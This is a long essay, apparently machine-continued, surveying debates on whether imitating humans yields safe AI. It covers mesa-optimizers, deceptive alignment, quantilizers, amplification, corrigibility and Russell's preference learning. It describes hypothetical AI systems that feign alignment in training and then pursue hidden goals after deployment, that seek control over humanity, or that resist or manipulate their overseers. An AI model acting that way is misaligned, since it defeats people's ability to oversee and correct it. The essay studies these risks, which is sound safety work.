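In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky granted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He also asked how fast this assurance disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and thought the answer depended on the kind of inexactness.

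Yudkowsky thought that if the copy differed from Christiano only in being five IQ points duller, we would still have a pretty good guarantee that a program it wrote to solve a Rubik's Cube contained no hidden phone transmitter. The copy would write worse code, but it would be just as honest. Yudkowsky thought we would lose that guarantee if we knew only that the copy passed a Turing test. He also didn't think it would help much to know that the copy's output was numerically close to Christiano's. Changing one character in a long program can make it delete every file less than a year old instead of every file more than a year old.

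Engineers would prefer the duller Christiano, but the usual training penalty gives them no way to specify that preference. Suppose a copy acts exactly like an honest programmer except that one action in a million, chosen at random, is a disaster she would never cause. Its average penalty is only about a millionth of a nat higher than a perfect copy's, and no realistic amount of testing on recorded behaviour would reveal this difference, known as the KL divergence. Yet over a million actions, the copy has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Swapping the human and the copy in the formula would make the divergence infinite, but to calculate it we would need to know that the programmer's probability of causing the disaster is exactly zero, which we can't learn from her records.

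Yudkowsky also thought that imitating people well is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that would beat Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could pass for a human at everything would therefore probably be cleverer than the humans it imitated, and quite capable of hiding things from them. Christiano wanted imperfect imitators whose mistakes would come from incompetence, so that they could be much less intelligent than the person they imitated without being less aligned.

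Wei Dai and Cohen disagreed about which mistakes an imitator would make first. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai asked how anyone could make a predictor focus on a person's values and strategic reasoning, when it might focus instead on irrelevant quirks, such as the way a particular picture sets off a memory. Cohen expected the errors of an imperfect imitator to be mostly in the quirks, because a person's behavior depends mainly on the task and how the person approaches it.

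An imperfect imitation could plausibly learn the skills a person uses all day, but it is less likely to learn their values, because training penalizes an error according to how often the behavior appears in the records. If a clerk misspells "receive" every morning and refuses a bribe once in ten years, a copy that spells the word correctly will be penalized far more often than one that accepts the bribe, even though the refusal is what we most need a copy to learn.

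### Planning without the human's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger gave a reason why imperfect imitation might produce dangerous aims as well as occasional disasters. He conjectured that a learner that imitates human decisions should come to plan roughly, but probably not exactly, as humans do, and so may end up with a planning process that isn't aligned with anyone.

The first step is the most secure. If someone plays chess by looking several moves ahead, no short list of habits can predict their moves, and the most compact way to predict them is to look ahead too. Krueger noted that the same would happen with any demonstrator, human or not, whose decisions come from long-term planning.

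The second step is also hard to dispute, since learners rarely get anything exactly right. The third depends on which details they get wrong. Krueger's example was a copy that loses the human's limits. Imagine a carpenter who makes 10 chairs a week by hand. She could stop for 30 weeks to build a workshop that makes 100 chairs a week. If she cares only about the next 20 weeks, she won't build it, because she would finish with no chairs instead of 200. The workshop would put her ahead only after about 33 weeks. A copy that has her love of chairs but no limit on how far it looks ahead will build the workshop, then a bigger one, and may eventually take her house apart for wood.

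A carpenter may be cautious about long projects because she is impatient or wants to go home for dinner. An imitation that leaves out this ordinary motive loses what kept her ambitions small. The copying error introduces the misalignment, so choosing a kinder carpenter would do little to prevent it.

Krueger listed two weaknesses in his argument besides the possibility that the mistakes are harmless. The human may know things that the learner doesn't, and the learner may then learn a process that looks very different from the human's. Engineers might also restrict the learner to models that can't plan, though that would presumably make it worse at imitating people who do.

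Hubinger and colleagues soon introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They called the training algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches for a network that scores well. If the network itself searches through plans, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one the engineers trained it on. Krueger later added a note to his post saying that the post could basically be read as an argument that imitating human decisions is especially likely to produce mesa-optimizers.

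In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts about AI, suggested that an imitator would begin as a jumble of rules of thumb. To imitate people well, it would eventually have to become more like an agent, with goals of its own. The first such agent would only roughly resemble the humans it imitated. Further training could make its values more human, so that it acted as people do because it wanted what they want. Or it could make the agent cleverer, so that it worked out what people would do and did that. Kokotajlo thought the second was more likely, and that the result would be something like a human but smarter, with values that were "more random and alien".

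If an imitator's values differed from those of the humans it imitates, the difference wouldn't show in training. An actor who despises his character can get better at playing him without coming to like him. Kokotajlo thought that once an agent had worked out what training rewarded, its values would stop affecting its behaviour, so training wouldn't correct them.

Another commenter in the thread suggested that the values might lag behind because a learner can pick up the general idea of pursuing a goal from watching people solve a few puzzles, but needs a huge amount of data to learn everything people care about. The commenter imagined trainers who value real experiences over fake ones but never have a reason to show it. Their imitation might fill the universe with people living in virtual-reality pods who don't know that their lives are fake. People rarely demonstrate values that nothing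 in their lives has threatened, so even a careful trainer might not notice this gap, which makes it more worrying than a missing time limit.

### Does the evidence rule out extreme planners?

Krueger explained in the same thread that he was worried about superhuman planning, which might be simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen answered this well, arguing that a Bayesian predictor would consider the hypothesis that the demonstrator is a superhuman planner with some goal, and immediately reject it. Such a planner would have taken over the world or done something comparably extreme, and the humans in the records did not.

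Suppose the learner starts out thinking the carpenter is a thousand times more likely to plan without limit than to look only 20 weeks ahead, because "without limit" is simpler. Then it sees her make a chair by hand on a day when she could have started the workshop. Say the limited planner would do this with probability 0.9 and the unlimited one with probability 0.01. The odds in favour of the unlimited planner drop from 1,000 to about 11. They fall to about 0.12 after a second such day and about 0.001 after a third, so three ordinary days are enough to outweigh a very strong preference for the simpler theory.

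But those days count as evidence only if the two planners would have acted differently on them. If the carpenter never had the land or the money for a workshop, both would have made chairs by hand, and the odds would stay at 1,000. As with the lack of world dictators, we learn little when someone doesn't do what she couldn't have done anyway. Cohen can reply that people have many smaller chances to be extreme, such as working all night, lying to every customer or spending every penny on chairs, and mostly don't take them. This is strong evidence against a planner that always goes to extremes, but weaker evidence against one that behaves normally until it has a really good opportunity.

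Krueger called Cohen's answer "a very good argument" but said he was still working out how decisive it was. He had doubts because he was thinking of a learner more like a neural network than a Bayesian predictor. He pictured a network learning through a series of sudden general insights, memorising exceptions in between. It might discover planning all at once and only later learn to plan with human limits and bad habits, leaving a "dangerous window of time" in between. An ideal Bayesian predictor would have compared the correct theory with the others from the beginning, whereas a network holds roughly one set of parameters at a time, which training nudges towards whatever improves its predictions next.

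Cohen also offered Kokotajlo a theorem about a predictor that always uses the most probable theory. If the predictor gives the true theory at least some probability to begin with, then with enough data its predictions come arbitrarily close to the truth, even for events far in the future. This would rule out an agent that behaves well now and treacherously later. But the theorem doesn't show that training a network will find the most probable theory, or how much data is enough. Cohen himself warned that engineers should still keep mesa-optimizers in mind if they used shortcuts to search for a theory, as they would have to.

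Wei Dai asked Cohen how engineers who use enormous computing power to find an algorithm too convoluted for anyone to understand can know that it will handle unfamiliar situations as a human would. Cohen said that if people were just stirring a pot until prediction seemed to emerge, he would want nothing to do with the result. He thought supervised learning was less messy than that, because only its predictions affect the world and those have to match the data. He also hoped that penalising models for using too much time or memory would eliminate unnecessary agents. Dai thought that stirring a pot was a fair description of how image recognition and language modelling had progressed so far.

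Dai had the stronger argument. Good predictions on the recorded data limit what a network can be, but the worry was about situations that weren't recorded. Cohen's penalty on time and memory might help, but it might also favour the unlimited planner, since a planner that leaves out its demonstrator's peculiar limits needs less memory.

### Planners inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter returned to these arguments in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argue that Krueger's story depends on confusing two meanings of competence. A person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense, while a machine that takes over the world to make sure the paper is good is competent in a quite different sense that no demonstration resembles. They ask how a learner could be clever enough to take over the world but not clever enough to tell the two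 apart.

They also consider a learner that sees some human actions happen to be optimal and concludes that people act optimally in those situations but not in others. They call this theory curiously cumbersome because it needs one rule for most of the data and special rules for the rest. And they expect an advanced learner to correct a mistaken theory if a small change would improve it.

An ideal predictor would behave as Cohen and Hutter describe. A neural network may not, if training produces a general rule with a patchwork of exceptions, as Krueger expected. Training also won't make the small change unless some of the data rewards it. Still, Cohen and Hutter's argument means that Krueger's defenders need to show that a realistic network would keep its unlimited planning after training on millions of examples of people being lazy, distracted and easily satisfied.

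Yudkowsky had suggested another way for a planner to appear. In Cohen and Hutter's version of his 2008 argument, a very good predictor must decide what to think about. To predict a chess player's next move, for example, it must choose which lines of play to examine. Some part of the predictor must make these choices with the goal of predicting accurately, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with complete control over humanity. This "attention director" would therefore try to gain that control, even though none of the people it was predicting would.

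Cohen and Hutter answer that the attention director's job ends as soon as the prediction comes out, so it has no use for a plan that takes years. It also needs some model of what its choices do. In the simplest model, they affect only the calculation in progress. In a more complicated one, the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, and unusual calculations might make the hardware leak signals into the outside world. The director has never seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation before the calculation finished, so nothing it has observed requires the complicated model. It should therefore keep the simple one and never look for ways to affect the outside world.

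Cohen and Hutter argue that the director couldn't plan using only what a good predictor of humans already knows, even if that includes everything about the Earth and its computers. To plan, the director must be able to work out what would happen if it chose differently, and no description of the Earth as it is contains that information. The director's possible choices would have to be connected to the states of one particular machine, which makes the model more complicated.

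The reply depends heavily on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are more likely. A network's training does tend to favour some simple solutions, but nobody has shown that it favours simplicity as Cohen and Hutter define it. Their point about the short deadline is stronger, because there is no obvious reason why a process trained only to improve the next prediction would have goals for the next century, whether or not it is Bayesian.

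Yudkowsky made the point more briefly in 2023, arguing that anything that can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning has the ability to do means-end reasoning somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter agree but deny that this is dangerous. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and it returns a plan. Suppose the imitator is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. Its subroutine may work out which emails to send, but the plan is only numbers in a computer's memory, and nothing gets manufactured until somebody sends the emails. The subroutine could act directly only if its task were to choose what to write in that memory, and the person being imitated never plans to do that.

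This is probably their best reply, and it doesn't depend on ideal prediction. It shows that a system can contain a planner without the planner controlling what the system does. But it doesn't answer Krueger, because in his story the planner chooses the imitator's actions, and an imitator connected to an email account really does send the emails. That is what the engineers wanted if the planner has inherited the human's goals and limits, but if it has lost the limits, the imitator will still carry out its plans.

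Cohen and Hutter also answer a stranger argument, which Christiano made in 2016 and considered only possibly correct. A predictor that gives weight to many complicated theories might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data it sees. These beings would imitate human behaviour accurately for a long time so that the predictor came to rely on their data, then slip in a few well-timed "mistakes" that served their own purposes. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might want to influence. A theory that specifies our world directly, without the beings, is simpler and explains the data equally well. Both arguments concern an ideal reasoner, so we can't infer much from either about a network that engineers train on a finite set of records.

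The hardest case is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In this scenario, a network contains an agent with its own goal, and the agent realises that it is in training. Training would change it if it behaved badly, so it imitates humans perfectly until the system is deployed, then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues took their examples from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and argued only that such deception *might* happen. Many people nevertheless apply the argument to imitation.

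Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that version. The first is that the agent would need beliefs that imitation gives it no reason to acquire. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer that will still exist after the next training step, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that it will later have a chance to act. A process that exists only because it helps predict the next action could do that without any of these beliefs, or even a view about what "it" is.

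This is less reassuring for an imitator of AI researchers than for one that learns only from videos of people stacking blocks. AI researchers often talk about training, testing and release, so the imitator would have to represent facts about these stages to predict what they say. It wouldn't follow that some agent inside the imitator would apply those facts to itself.

Cohen and Hutter's other reason concerns how networks learn. A deceptive imitator produces accurate outputs, so part of it must work out what a human would do. During training, the scheming agent inside it does nothing useful except approve that part's answers. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent to a queen who has great power but must never use it, and whose job a rock could do just as well. Training should therefore replace the agent with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. If the same parameters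 serve both the agent and the imitation, the scheming ability should fade, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would forget the music if it were then trained only on pictures.

This directly contradicts Kokotajlo's suggestion that training would leave a hidden agent's values alone. It is also the only point that Cohen and Hutter argue mainly from how real networks learn, and they are notably less confident about it. They say that the argument isn't conclusive, that it depends on the network's design, and that reusing the same parameters in different places complicates it. The strength of the pressure also depends on how much the network's predictions would improve if it could use the space the agent takes up. Training would probably remove the agent from a small network that needs every parameter to predict people well. In a very large network with spare capacity,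 removing the agent might improve predictions only slightly, and training could take a long time to do it.

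## How copying at scale could enlarge human flaws

The critics' fourth premise is that running copies at scale enlarges whatever flaws they have, whether those flaws came from the human or from the copying. "Scale" covered at least three things in the debate. Engineers could run more copies of the same mind. They could have a machine choose, from all the actions a person might take, only those that score best on some goal. Or they could combine many copies into one reasoner that is cleverer than any of its members. Christiano mostly used "amplification" for combining copies, but all three methods can enlarge a flaw, each in a different way.

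### More copies of the same mind

Extra copies can make a system safer. Suppose five engineers vote on whether a bridge design is sound, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them slip on the same design, and the chance of that is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. This is an instance of a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) restates it, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters rises, and approaches certainty as that number grows without limit. The voters have to be right more often than not, and their mistakes have to be independent.

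Now suppose that none of the five engineers knows that a certain steel turns brittle in the cold, and that 5% of designs use it. They approve all of those designs unanimously, so the vote is wrong 5% of the time. A million voters who didn't know about the steel would be wrong just as often. Most groups make some shared mistakes and some independent ones. If all the engineers misjudge the same 1% of designs and their other mistakes are independent, five votes cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.06%, but no number of votes can cut it below 1%.

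Five copies of one engineer are likely to be near the bad end of this range. They all have the same memories, whereas five different engineers went to different schools and have seen different bridges fail. If the copies also start from the same saved state and read the same drawings, they will tend to overlook the same things. Voting would remove their typing errors, much as the clean-up effect removed the human pilots' twitches, but it would not correct mistaken beliefs that they all share.

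Shared flaws are also worse than independent ones when the copies work separately. Imagine a million copies of a bank clerk, each of whom steals on one day in a million. If they steal independently, the bank has about one thief a day, which it can probably afford. If the same trigger tempts them all, such as a rumour that the bank is about to fail, then all million steal on the same day, about once every 2,700 years on average. The average number of thefts is the same, but a bank that watched the second group for a century would probably see no thefts and conclude that the clerks were honest.

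Christiano had separate remedies for independent failures and shared ones. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagined a copy of himself who, on one day in a million, is "struck by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". Reliability amplification would combine several such copies into a group that fails this way on only one day in a billion. In a simple version, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for the proposals it approves of, so two sound copies can outvote a bad one.

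Putting copies to work together makes failures more common, so the method also needs a way to reduce them, such as majority voting. If a task takes ten copies, each fails 1% of the time, and one bad answer spoils the result, then the result is bad almost 10% of the time. Suppose each round of combining copies makes failure ten times as likely, and a vote among three then goes wrong only if at least two of them fail. A system with an initial failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1% after combining and falls to about 0.03% after voting, so it ends up safer. One that starts at 1% rises to 10%, falls only to 2.8%, and gets worse again in the next round. In this example, the method works only if the original copies fail less than about 0.3% of the time.

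Real decisions are harder to vote on than arithmetic problems. There may be 99 good answers and one bad one, and if the sound copies can't agree on one good answer, the vote won't single out the bad one. A bad member who is much cleverer than the others may also persuade them. As a commenter pointed out, voting increases errors on questions that a copy usually gets wrong. If each of five copies independently fails 60% of the time, the majority fails 68% of the time.

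Voting also doesn't protect against an argument that would corrupt any copy who read it, the sort of weakness Dai meant by "human safety problems." Christiano accepted that if ten copies of himself saw such an argument, all ten would behave badly. He used the term "security amplification" for building a group that is harder to attack than its members. No copy in such a group would read the whole argument, so none would feel its full persuasive force. One might check whether the fourth step follows from the third while another looked up a date.

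For this to work, the pieces must be simpler than the simplest message that can corrupt a copy. Christiano suggested measuring the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q if he chose questions at random in various sensible ways. He thought testers could search about 100 million random questions for one that corrupts a careful person, and he felt pretty safe relying on questions that simple. At 10³⁰ questions he felt pretty unsafe, and he wasn't sure where in between the trouble would start. That is an enormous range to be unsure about.

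Some skills, such as translation in Dai's example, also can't be split into small tasks. A translator uses the whole sentence at once and can't explain most of what she knows, so a group whose members each see two or three words will translate badly. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds the group might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called this an "impoverished overseer" and hoped that enough such overseers together could still reason about anything that matters. He later concluded that splitting up questions can't provide security on its own.

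### Choosing harder among human actions

Even a single machine can enlarge a human flaw if it considers everything the human might do and picks the option that scores best. Suppose a trader commits fraud in one decision out of a million. A machine that picks whichever of the trader's possible actions would make the most money may well commit fraud every time.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, later the lead author of MIRI's agenda, proposed a compromise between imitation and optimization called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions a trusted source might take by how well they serve a goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the source. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the best-scoring action the source could take. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. You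 will very likely get a good one, whereas someone who searched the heap as hard as possible for high-scoring apples might end up choosing among only bad ones.

Taylor proved a limit on the damage. Let γ(a) be the probability that the source takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer ignores every action outside the top fraction and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1. Q(a) is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, and is never negative, then

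Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of actions has an expected cost at most 1/q times the source's. In MIRI's examples, choosing from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on the source, and choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

If the trader commits fraud once in a million decisions and q is 0.001, the quantilizer commits fraud at most once in a thousand decisions. That is far better than committing fraud every time, but it could still be a thousand times the trader's rate. The quantilizer could plausibly reach this limit because fraud pays well, so all of the trader's possible frauds may fall within the top thousandth of actions ranked by profit.

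For a trader who commits fraud once in a thousand decisions, the same calculation gives a limit of 1, which is no protection. The designers therefore need to know how often their trusted human does something terrible, even if it is extremely rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would have to watch about three million decisions and see no fraud.

They also need an accurate imitation of the trader, because in practice the quantilizer would get its options from an imitation. Choosing hard among those options enlarges copying errors as readily as the trader's own flaws. If a small copying error makes the imitation commit fraud once in 10,000 decisions, the limit on the chance of fraud rises from 0.1% to 10%.

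The penalty for straying from a predictor of human behaviour has a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues proved that it can constrain a machine very little after an event with no precedent in the records, because an ideal Bayesian predictor then gives some weight to every simple pattern of behaviour, and "get as much reward as possible" is a simple pattern. A machine can wait for such an event and then pursue its reward with little penalty. More training data barely helps, because simple events without precedent keep occurring. When they trained the language model Mixtral with rewards and this kind of penalty, it exploited the predictor's failure to rule out simple behaviour, with results they judged bad but not catastrophic.

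MIRI also warned that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q can apply again at every step, so a six-step plan, with q set to 0.1 at each step, could become up to a million times as likely as it was for the human.

Taylor's limit assumes that hidden effects are always bad, or at least never very good. Suppose a doctor often chats with patients, which occasionally uncovers a serious illness, and has a few other habits that occasionally do hidden harm. On average, the hidden effects cancel out. A quantilizer that ranks her actions by patients seen per hour might drop the chatting and keep the harmful habits, so her average would not limit the harm it could do. *When to use quantilization* concludes that for a fully general task, where hidden effects could be huge in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

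Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from what the designer really wanted. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards, and a machine trained on the score alone leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from about 3,800 human attempts did better, and the strictest, with q at 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, driving a car between hills and playing pinball, the quantilizers beat the machine trained on the score alone but did somewhat worse than imitation. Taylor's guarantee covered only the pinball task.

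### Many humans in one reasoner

Christiano hoped to exceed human ability by combining copies, without selecting strongly among their actions. His method, iterated distillation and amplification, is the practical version of HCH. Hugh consults copies of a trained AI instead of perfect copies of himself. In the amplification step, Hugh splits a hard question into parts and sends them to many copies of the AI. In the distillation step, engineers train a new AI to give the team's answers much faster, and the cycle repeats. If Hugh uses 100 copies each time, after three rounds a single AI stands in for about a million helpers.

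Christiano compared his method to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and a network learns to predict which move the search will select. The improved network then guides a deeper search. Yudkowsky replied that Go has a clear outside score, winning or losing, and that a network with only its own evaluations of its moves might stop improving however many times engineers repeated the process. Christiano agreed that his method couldn't do better than letting Hugh think for an arbitrarily long time, but he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers.

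Yudkowsky's main objection in 2018 was that a system made of good parts need not be good itself. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room following rules so elaborate that his replies to Chinese messages make perfect sense. Searle used the story to argue that following rules doesn't amount to understanding. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the man didn't. But if the room ordered dinner in Chinese, the man would have no way to make it order what he liked. Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of them seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

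Suppose each member of a group is clever enough to learn algebra by the end of the day, but not calculus. If the group somehow designs an AI using advanced calculus, none of its members will understand the design, so none can tell whether it is for good or evil. Something similar happened during the Second World War at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where young women adjusted dials on machines that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. Hardly any of them knew what the machines were for, so their views on bombing cities did not affect the result.

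Christiano's copies had only a day each because engineers would need many training examples and couldn't collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky was happier with the idea of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things, though it might still go wrong in the ways civilisations do.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the principle that good parts make a good whole. He thought misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures". A group creates such a pressure when it searches for whatever plan scores best, but not when it adds up a column of figures. He planned to start with weak agents that do no dangerous searching, combine them without introducing any, and repeat the process. On this view, the women at Oak Ridge could unknowingly help build a bomb only because someone else was directing their work towards one.

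This is a good answer to the general objection, but it leaves whoever organises the group with a difficult job. Christiano described how innocent questions could create the pressure. One copy asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. A system that acts on the answer is pursuing a fixed description, and if the description is wrong, it has a reason to stop the user from correcting it. Christiano thought the second copy should instead ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess. He didn't think good sense would be enough, because a sensible person could easily miss the difference. The humans would need a theory of which kinds of searching are dangerous, and nobody had one.

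Copying at scale could also turn ordinary impatience into a larger problem. A critic on LessWrong imagined Hugh asking several copies for a plan and stopping them all as soon as he sees one he likes. Engineers then train the next AI on the results, which favours whatever wins Hugh's approval fastest. After a few rounds they may have an AI that is extremely good at manipulating Hugh. Nobody would have chosen to select for manipulation, and no bound like the quantilizer's 1/q would limit the selection.

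Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies could carry out a dangerous search without realising it, and that his plan would then have made no progress. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether a group could do superhuman work without such a search. Christiano hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them experimentally.

### Can people teach an AI to accept correction?

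Christiano wanted the copies to be corrigible, but he didn't need them to share all of the user's values. "Corrigible" usually means willing to let overseers make corrections, retrain the AI or shut it down. In *Corrigibility*, he used the word more broadly, for AI that helps people find and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of their resources. He hoped that an AI that started out roughly corrigible would help its overseers make it more corrigible, so that small errors would shrink with each round instead of growing.

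Dai doubted that an AI could safely learn to be helpful from people. Someone who is trying to be helpful forms a picture of the user, guesses what an ambiguous request means, and weighs it against the user's other interests. She can't spell out how she does this, just as a translator can't spell out how she translates. If she teaches the AI by handling whole tasks, a manipulative message might corrupt her, and the AI would then learn from her. Engineers could protect her by showing her only fragments of tasks, but then she couldn't use most of what she knows, and the AI would learn to be an overly literal assistant with little judgement. Dai thought that letting the AI consult other people later wouldn't help, because they too would have to be shown either whole tasks or fragments.

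Christiano answered that an overly literal assistant is incompetent, not incorrigible. Dai had given the example of an AI that you ask to make some money and that secretly hacks into your bank because it doesn't know you would object. Christiano considered this a mistake that a competent AI should be able to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew you would correct it. He thought people could recover from most honest mistakes as long as the AI wasn't trying to stop them.

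Dai admitted that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "alignment", and their discussions led Christiano to write up his definition of it as trying to do what the operator wants. But Dai still wanted to know whether an AI taught from fragments could become competent enough to attract users and protect them from rival AIs not limited to such training. Christiano expected experiments to help answer this. Armstrong objected in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that nobody knew how to ensure even that an AI's answers were informative. Christiano agreed that the concept was "definitely not" pinned down and that no known training method would guarantee it.

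Christiano's distinction makes the literal-minded assistant much less frightening. It doesn't address the risk that a manipulative message will sway a teacher who handles whole tasks, and engineers will need that teacher if the fragments turn out to be useless. *Corrigibility Transformation* avoids the need for the teacher by changing the AI's goal directly. It describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance, using predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could block updates without penalty. Such an AI accepts changes that arrive through designated channels, so someone who manipulated the people in charge of those channels could still change it for the worse.

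### Splitting up real work

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied whether people can split hard thinking into small, self-contained pieces, an approach it called factored cognition. It built two web apps for this research (Ought, 2018). In Mosaic, people answered a question by passing parts of it to others, and Relay let them find their own ways of dividing the work.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment run from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried. This player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task,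 such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. An organiser thought little could be concluded, since the difficulties might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could check an argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined them. Each step went to at least four judges, and the system accepted the original claim only if the judges found every step likely. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false.

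Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the system accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. It was right about 69% of the time, compared with 65% with one layer and 51% if it had rejected every claim. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave 55% or 59%.

Under one rule the system accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations described them as "kids" and "brats", which suggests high-school students, but the full review made clear that they were immature adults. No short quotation could show this, so the second expert had little to reply with. The judges were different people and still erred on the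 same claims, and copies of a single judge would probably do so more often.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, pointed out that these experiments used human participants and no machine learning. The experiments provide only weak evidence on whether groups can split up hard thinking, because a tree with two layers could fail where a far larger one would succeed. They provide very little evidence on Yudkowsky's other worry, since nobody tested whether a group of decent people would pursue a bad goal that none of them could see.

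Language models made it easier to try more steps. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered at once. With three levels, the figures fell to 17% and 1.6%. Splitting up the work helped at every depth, but the final answer was right only if every step was.

Voting can remove most of these slips. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes MAKER, a system that votes across independent samples from language models and completed a million steps without an error. This is what Christiano wanted from reliability amplification, on a task where a program could verify each step. When language models have to check each other, the main difficulty is getting checks whose errors are independent. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*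 adds a stage to Condorcet's vote in which agents calibrate their confidence over a series of tasks, without getting better at the tasks. This should help a group whose unreliable members can find out that they are unreliable, but it helps less against a mistake that every copy makes confidently. If a model has learned from people to flatter whoever is asking, nearly every sample may do so, and the majority answer will then be a flattering one.

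## Learning what people value instead of copying what they do

Some critics of imitation thought machines should learn what people value by studying their behavior, without copying it. A machine that imitates flatterers will flatter, but an anthropologist at a royal court can work out that the courtiers praise the king's poetry because they want land, without becoming a flatterer.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He answered the worry that machines would adopt the sins of the people they observe by pointing out that criminologists don't become criminals. In his example, an official demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children's university. Russell's machine would learn that the official badly wants his children to be educated, rather than learning to take bribes itself. It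 would then look for ways to help him that don't harm anyone else.

Russell's machine aims only to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those are and learns about them from people's choices. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch has probably noticed that the machine is about to do something she wouldn't like. In an earlier article, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gave the example of a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

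### A driver who speeds when late

Suppose a woman drives through her village at 30 miles an hour when she has plenty of time and at 45 when she is late for work. A behavioural clone trained on her journeys will do the same.

A machine that infers preferences looks for wants that would explain her driving. It might conclude that she very much wants to be on time, and that she drives slowly on other days because she doesn't want to hit anyone. It could then wake her ten minutes earlier, which the clone would never do because she never did it herself. Researchers have built simple systems that learn preferences from imperfect demonstrations, and these systems sometimes invent their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes self-driving cars that started backing up a little at four-way stops to let human drivers know they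 could go first.

But it matters why the woman speeds. She may think the risk of killing someone is a thousand times smaller than it is. If so, a machine with an accurate estimate will serve her better by slowing down. Or she may know the risk and not care much about strangers, in which case a machine that served only her would speed too. Inferring what she values can correct mistakes in how she pursues her aims, but the machine would still inherit any flaws in the aims themselves.

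Russell answers that the machine serves everybody, so it also has to count the pedestrians' wish to stay alive. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as saying that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins every time. Most people would agree, but the machine doesn't learn this by watching the driver or the believer, so somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how much.

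### Three readings of the same driving

The machine also has to find out which kind of flaw it is looking at, and behaviour can't tell it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in a simple setting. They describe a person by two things. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all her intelligence, haste and bias. The machine sees only the result, her policy π, which lists what she does in every situation:

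p(R) = π

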